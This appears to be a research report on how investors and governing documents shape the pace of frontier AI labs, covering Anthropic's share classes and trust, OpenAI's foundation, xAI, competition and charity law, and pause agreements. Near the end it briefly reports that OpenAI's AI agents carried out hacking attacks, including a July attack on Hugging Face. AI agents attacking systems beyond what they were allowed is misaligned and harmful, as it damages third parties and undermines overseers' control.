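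Both results make it more plausible that DeepMind's and Anthropic's early investors sped up the labs they backed. They are weaker evidence that those investors sped up the frontier. Patents are a poor measure of a model's capability, and few of the companies in these studies needed nearly as much compute as a frontier lab. The 1979 change also increased the supply of money from many investors at once. Removing one investor is a much smaller change, because the others can still fund the lab.

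## Governing documents: what control the funders obtained

A funder can also affect a lab's pace by influencing its decisions. Among the early funders, Musk sought control of OpenAI in 2017 and stopped giving when he didn't get it, Open Philanthropy obtained a board seat with its grant, and Tallinn declined one at Anthropic. Amazon and Google later invested hundreds of times more in Anthropic than any of the three had given a lab, and received shares that carry almost no votes.

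### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Before the November 2026 listing, Anthropic's investors could choose one of its seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of early October. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company, could choose the other four. An earlier charter gave the investors' director more power. Certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board, meaning five of seven directors.

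The trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but by October it had filled only three of its four seats. Its directors therefore made up half of the six-member board, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The listing gave the founders control over the investors' seat as well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
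|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

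The founders' share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight follows from the percentage:

votes of the Class F share = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × votes of all Class A shares

When there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sold 2 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money this way without weakening the founders' control.

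The founders' control is also largely separate from their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares equal about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% without losing the controlling vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

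Four of the seven founders can normally decide how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Outside shareholders could then decide the matter, but not Amazon or Google, whose Class N shares gain votes only when someone unconnected with them buys the shares.

Anthropic justified the founders' share by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* gives another reason, from two people familiar with the plan: it would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The founders had never had extra votes.

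Investors often accept such terms when they want the shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could not forbid it, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could advise the company and replace the directors they appointed. With all four seats filled, those directors could vote to hold the model back or dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors.

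This would take time, and the managers might release the model first. The law professor Kevin Frazier said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such a decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors.

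In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is chiefly known for work on AI safety, though Anthropic presents the trust as a source of expertise in that field, among others. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

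According to thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Current employees, many of whom work for the founders and own Anthropic shares, might therefore settle a dispute between founders and trustees. Their pledges reduce what they would personally gain from a higher share price, but don't make them independent of the company.

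Trust-appointed directors hold some important posts. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and the former White House official Chris Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominations and governance committee. At most listed companies, only independent directors may sit on that committee.

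The founders' control ends only after most have left. If the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic would then cancel the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Class A shareholders would gain control of general votes and of the board seats that the trust doesn't fill, but the trust would keep its board majority. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders could not replace all the elected directors in a single year.

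### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director, under a memorandum with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes. The foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds, a more direct power over releases than any that Anthropic's trustees have.

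However, an internal OpenAI group first assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee intervenes only if it learns of a problem and chooses to act. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals, under which it would mainly have given out grants. She still worries because many foundation directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

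OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The same is true of Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano is a prominent researcher on AI risk who also helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT.

Microsoft came out of the restructuring with about 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the foundation, but it has less say than the foundation over who sits on the board. Its influence comes mostly from contracts. In their October 2025 agreement, the companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

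The agreement also changed the terms covering AGI. Previously, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. The board could therefore, in principle, have kept OpenAI's most powerful technology from its largest investor. The 2025 terms let Microsoft use models developed after AGI, and require an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI has achieved it. The non-profit therefore lost a possible way to restrain a commercial partner, although the change did not give Microsoft power to set OpenAI's pace.

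### The five days of November 2023

The best-known attempt to use a lab's governing documents against its chief executive failed within days. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him. None of the four represented an investor, and even Microsoft had no seat on the board.

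Investors began pressing for Altman's return almost at once. On November 20 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman four days after firing him, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

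The employees probably had more power over the outcome than the investors did, because the directors could ignore a shareholder's complaint but could not run a lab without staff. But Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much easier to carry out, since they could leave together, keep working with Altman and still have plenty of compute. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Their loyalty to Altman and their financial interests both gave them a reason to sign the letter, so it can't show which mattered more.

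An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode does not prove that investors defeated a board that wanted to slow AI down. The directors' defeat shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, since its main power is to choose directors who could dismiss Amodei.

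Microsoft helped bring Altman back to OpenAI without any of the formal powers Musk had demanded in 2017. It then received a non-voting observer seat on the company's new board, which it gave up in 2024.

### xAI: the funder in charge

Musk controls xAI through its parent, SpaceX, and so has the control there that he failed to get at OpenAI. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's listing the same year, which spread power among seven people. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024, and it has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

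This control has let Musk change the lab's direction quickly. He sped up xAI by having its first data centre built unusually fast when he wanted to catch OpenAI. He later rented the whole data centre to Anthropic for the income, which took computing power away from Grok. A lab with several powerful shareholders might have spent months arguing over either decision.

Investors who disagreed had little recourse. The public shareholders who bought shares in SpaceX in June 2026 cannot outvote Musk on how much of their money he spends on AI.

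### Whether investors push labs to go faster

The clearest evidence that investors push for speed comes from the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and part of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. Neither company can vote on Anthropic's decisions, and Amazon agreed to limit its stake to 12%, but a lab that needs this money still has a reason to release products and fill data centres on schedule.

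Debt adds to this pressure. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. If Anthropic issued $10 billion of these notes and neither repaid nor converted them, it would owe about $15.6 billion after five years. New notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period carry 13% interest, and at that rate $10 billion would grow to about $19 billion over five years. Anthropic could afford to delay one model, but a long halt would leave it with growing debts and little new revenue.

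There is much less evidence that investors have ordered labs to hurry or punished them for stopping. Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026, and investors still ordered far more shares than it offered that November. OpenAI paused more of its work and drew less interest than it expected when it tried to raise money that autumn. But its losses were also growing, so the pauses may have had little to do with the weaker interest.

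Competition may push labs harder than any shareholder does. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic is willing to admit outside safety evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The founders would face this pressure from rivals even if they owned every share, though investors' money is part of the reason those rivals are so strong.

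### Whether founders and trusts protect caution

Anthropic's governance rules are meant to let it put safety ahead of profit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns shareholders its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, investors would find it hard to argue that a costly delay was improper in itself.

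Anthropic made several cautious decisions before the Class F share existed, so the founders' 50.1% can't explain them. It held back Claude before ChatGPT appeared, limited the release of Claude Mythos in 2026 and paused risky training that summer. The founders evidently had enough influence as managers, and their investors either agreed with them or didn't stop them.

Anthropic and OpenAI each announced their pauses as the company's own decisions, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee asked for them. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much.

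Founder control protects caution only if the founders are cautious. In 2023, Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause and also started xAI. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety. The activists wanted more caution than the company did but didn't have the votes to get it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times.

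Anthropic's founders could similarly defeat a shareholder proposal to slow down. The main protection against that is the trust, which could appoint directors more cautious than the founders. It has not yet had to do so during a public dispute in which a valuable model was ready for release and the staff sided with the founders.

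## Rules on who may fund frontier labs, and proposals for new ones

Governments can limit how much control funders gain over a lab, but they have seldom used their powers to stop anyone from funding one. The laws that apply were not designed to control how fast AI develops. Charity law protects the purpose of a gift, competition law limits market power, foreign investment review protects national security, and securities law requires companies to tell shareholders what they are buying.

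### Charity law and OpenAI

Charity law applies to OpenAI because its first donors gave to a non-profit. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI registered its non-profit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

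OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, also investigated. A year later, both agreed not to object to a revised plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

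Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its mission against shareholders' profits. Under one condition of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If a new model would earn OpenAI $10 billion, the directors may consider that money when they set the model's price, but not when they decide whether it is safe to release.

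The memorandum also restricts what investors can buy. OpenAI needs the non-profit's written approval to create shares that vote on directors, other than certain Class B shares. The non-profit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which gives him time to go to court but no power to veto the change. No condition limits who may invest, how much they invest or how quickly OpenAI spends the money.

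A coalition of more than 60 California non-profits asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, citing the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. An independent charity would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but it might have received money rather than the power to choose OpenAI's directors. A year after the deal, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by campaigners critical of the company.

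On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance law rather than charity law. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee was central to the 2025 conditions.

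Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. If he wins, the court could slow OpenAI's research more than the 2025 conditions have, but it would do so by changing how the company tests models, not how it raises money.

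California has a financial reason to go easy on the labs, though it still sued OpenAI. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Of the existing laws, charity law offers the most control over early funding from individuals, but only when that money is a gift. It offers much less control over Anthropic and xAI, because their early backers bought shares in the companies.

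### Competition law and the cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The cloud companies' publicly reported investments had reached $24.3 billion when FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

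Along with equity, the cloud companies obtained rights that varied by deal, including shares of revenue, exclusivity and consultation on important decisions. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, an arrangement critics object to as circular financing. At least some of the companies considered whether a cloud supplier might buy its partner outright.

FTC staff thought the deals could harm competition. A cloud company might favour its partner when computing power is scarce, leaving less for other labs. A lab that has promised billions to one supplier, and written its software for that supplier's chips, may find it hard to switch. The supplier may also learn enough about the lab's methods and customers to improve its own competing models. The first concern matters most for the pace of AI, because an investment could speed up one lab by slowing another,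 without advancing the frontier much.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the report and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic has since more than doubled from the $8 billion that the FTC staff recorded, and Google's has grown about ninefold from $2.55 billion. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic new demands for documents in October 2026, but *OpenAI Report Card* describes these as part of a consumer protection investigation into safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, not into who owns the labs.

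Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of the same deals as possible mergers. It can review a deal only if one company gains enough control over another and the deal passes a size test. The lowest level of control is material influence (the ability to affect a company's policy). The higher levels are de facto control (the ability to decide that policy) and full legal control.

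| Deal | Decision | Main reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | CMA could review it but cleared it, because Inflection had little UK business |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small in the UK to qualify |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Did not qualify for review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No move from material influence to de facto control |

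The Microsoft decision shows how much influence an investor can acquire without triggering a review. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. The CMA began looking into the partnership after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, because Microsoft might have gained more control by helping bring him back.

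The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its supply of computing and its rights to OpenAI's technology. It found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had begun to get computing elsewhere. After 15 months, the CMA therefore decided that it had no power to review the partnership, but said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Critics suspected that government pressure to promote growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Nothing in the CMA's summary supports this suspicion.

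The size test makes early investments especially hard to review. Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic on important business matters and to be told of a possible takeover in time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. But Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant UK market, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed CMA investigation into partnership between Amazon and Anthropic*. OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 had nothing to sell, so their first funding would have been even less likely to meet the test. Anthropic would probably meet it now. If only 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026 came from Britain, its UK turnover for those six months would be $163 million.

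The Inflection case extended British merger law to some hiring deals. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's core team, together with access to its technology, as the acquisition of a business, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024). A large company therefore can't avoid merger review in Britain simply by hiring a lab's staff without buying the company.

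### Foreign and state-backed money

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and the president can block a deal. Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to nonpublic technical information.

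A sovereign fund can often avoid these powers by accepting a passive stake, which gives the fund less influence but gives the lab just as much cash. The rules therefore limit foreign control more than foreign funding. The committee's cases are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether it has examined a particular investment.

The state-backed investors GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority bought shares directly from Anthropic, while Abu Dhabi's ATIC bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate. MGX, another Abu Dhabi state investor, joined SoftBank and Oracle in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, which had a planned initial investment of $100 billion. A ban on state money would have changed who bought the FTX estate's shares, without that change affecting Anthropic's budget. It could also have left Stargate short of cash unless other investors stepped in.

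### What a listed lab must disclose

Anthropic's prospectus showed that in June 2026 the company owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes and could issue up to $77 billion more to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to Hindustan Times. It also had a $15 billion credit line from banks. Totals of money already raised leave out this promised funding, which helps a lab sign contracts for chips years ahead.

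The prospectus also supports one of the FTC's concerns. Anthropic warned that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. Anthropic had a legal reason to list every plausible risk, so the warning does not prove that the cloud companies have favoured their own models.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, but ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before the company goes public. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. He, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

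OpenAI's leaders have invested in its suppliers. If OpenAI spends other investors' money at those suppliers, the leaders' own holdings may rise in value. That could give them a personal reason to expand faster, though the holdings alone do not show that this incentive has influenced any contract.

Securities law is unlikely to slow the funding of AI. The disclosure it requires can frighten investors, but it also makes strangers willing to buy shares, as it did in Anthropic's public offering. Disclosure also comes late, as outsiders did not get a full set of accounts from Anthropic until five years after its first funding round.

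### Laws aimed at developers

Most of what labs do to manage AI risk is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place their main safety duties for the most powerful models on the companies that develop or provide those models. These duties affect investors indirectly, if compliance costs money or delays a product.

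The latest lawsuits also target developers. On November 12, 2026, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups sued Google, one of Anthropic's largest investors, as a frontier AI company in its own right. They did not sue Amazon or Microsoft, which have also invested billions in the labs.

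Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would directly affect the pace of research, because OpenAI could not avoid it by raising more money.

Labs and their funders also try to influence the rules. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. President Trump has opposed a slowdown and signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. In September 2026 he and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord promising "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The signers included the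 heads of Google and Nvidia, which have both invested in Anthropic, but the accord does not limit investment.

### Changing who pays, and on what terms

To regulate funding directly, a government could start by requiring private labs to name their large backers and publish the terms, for both early gifts and corporate stakes. Such a rule would have quickly settled how much Musk gave OpenAI and how heavily Anthropic depended on FTX. But disclosure would not reduce a lab's funding, and a list of famous backers might attract more.

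Safety conditions could have a stronger effect. An investor might release money in stages, each after an outside auditor had approved the lab's safeguards. But a lab with other offers can refuse. Anthropic's public offering had so many willing buyers that a single buyer would have had no power to demand conditions. DeepMind's first backers and OpenAI's early donors were in a much better position to insist because they had few competitors. Conditions would work on today's corporate money only if the law or an agreement among the largest investors imposed them on everyone.

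Regulators could instead limit the stake that a supplier of chips or cloud services may own in a lab. Amazon has already accepted such a limit at Anthropic. A legal limit would reduce conflicts of interest, but suppliers could still support a lab heavily through discounts, loans or guarantees, as Broadcom has by backing Anthropic's chip loans. The limit would not affect early funding from individuals, and it might change the form of corporate funding more than the amount.

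Public funding would work by replacing private money. In 2017 a government could easily have paid for the processors Sutskever wanted, which would have made OpenAI less dependent on Musk. Matching a leading lab today would cost billions of dollars every few months. A public lab that competed at the frontier might also add to the race, since an extra team can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Public compute for universities or safety research would avoid much of that problem, but it would not replace the private money that pays for frontier models.

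### Agreements on pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that American frontier labs slow down together, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. If every lab had to follow the same limit, investors could not avoid it by moving money to a less cautious lab, so it would apply to today's corporate money whatever its source. It would not have affected the gifts and investments used to found the labs unless it also covered organisations far from the frontier.

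Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei. He argued that if experiments are unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that developers are already liable for the damage their models do. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal, but his argument has some merit because a uniform pace would also hold back labs that work safely. However, liability applies only after the damage is done, and a lab may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

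Foreign competition is a harder problem. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and check data centres.

Gan tests whether such a pause could last. In his model a country that is behind advances in two ways:

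follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part represents learning from the leader. With δ at about 0.106, this learning closes about 11% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If only the leader pauses, the follower catches up in 12 months. In the model, some domestic safety rules raise worldwide risk because they let the follower catch up when both countries' systems are already very capable.

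If both countries pause, each still has a reason to cheat, and the other needs time to discover it and respond. The time available shrinks because the countries keep adding chips during the pause. At the growth rate Gan assumes, research capacity doubles every year. Two years into a pause, a follower that cheated could reach the leader's frozen level in 5.74 months instead of 12.

Inspectors then have to check more often, until the inspections cost more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens when the response time falls to 6.89 months.

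| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Not even at the start |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, nearly twice the longest period in the table. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures show why an agreement that is stable in its first year may not be stable in its third. They do not predict when a real treaty would fail, because they depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose.

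Funding matters even during a pause because it pays for new chips, which shorten the response time. A treaty could prevent this by limiting new computing capacity as well as research. But labs have already signed long contracts for future capacity, and many of Anthropic's suppliers expect payment whether or not it uses the machines. A government that imposed such a limit would have to decide who bears the loss.
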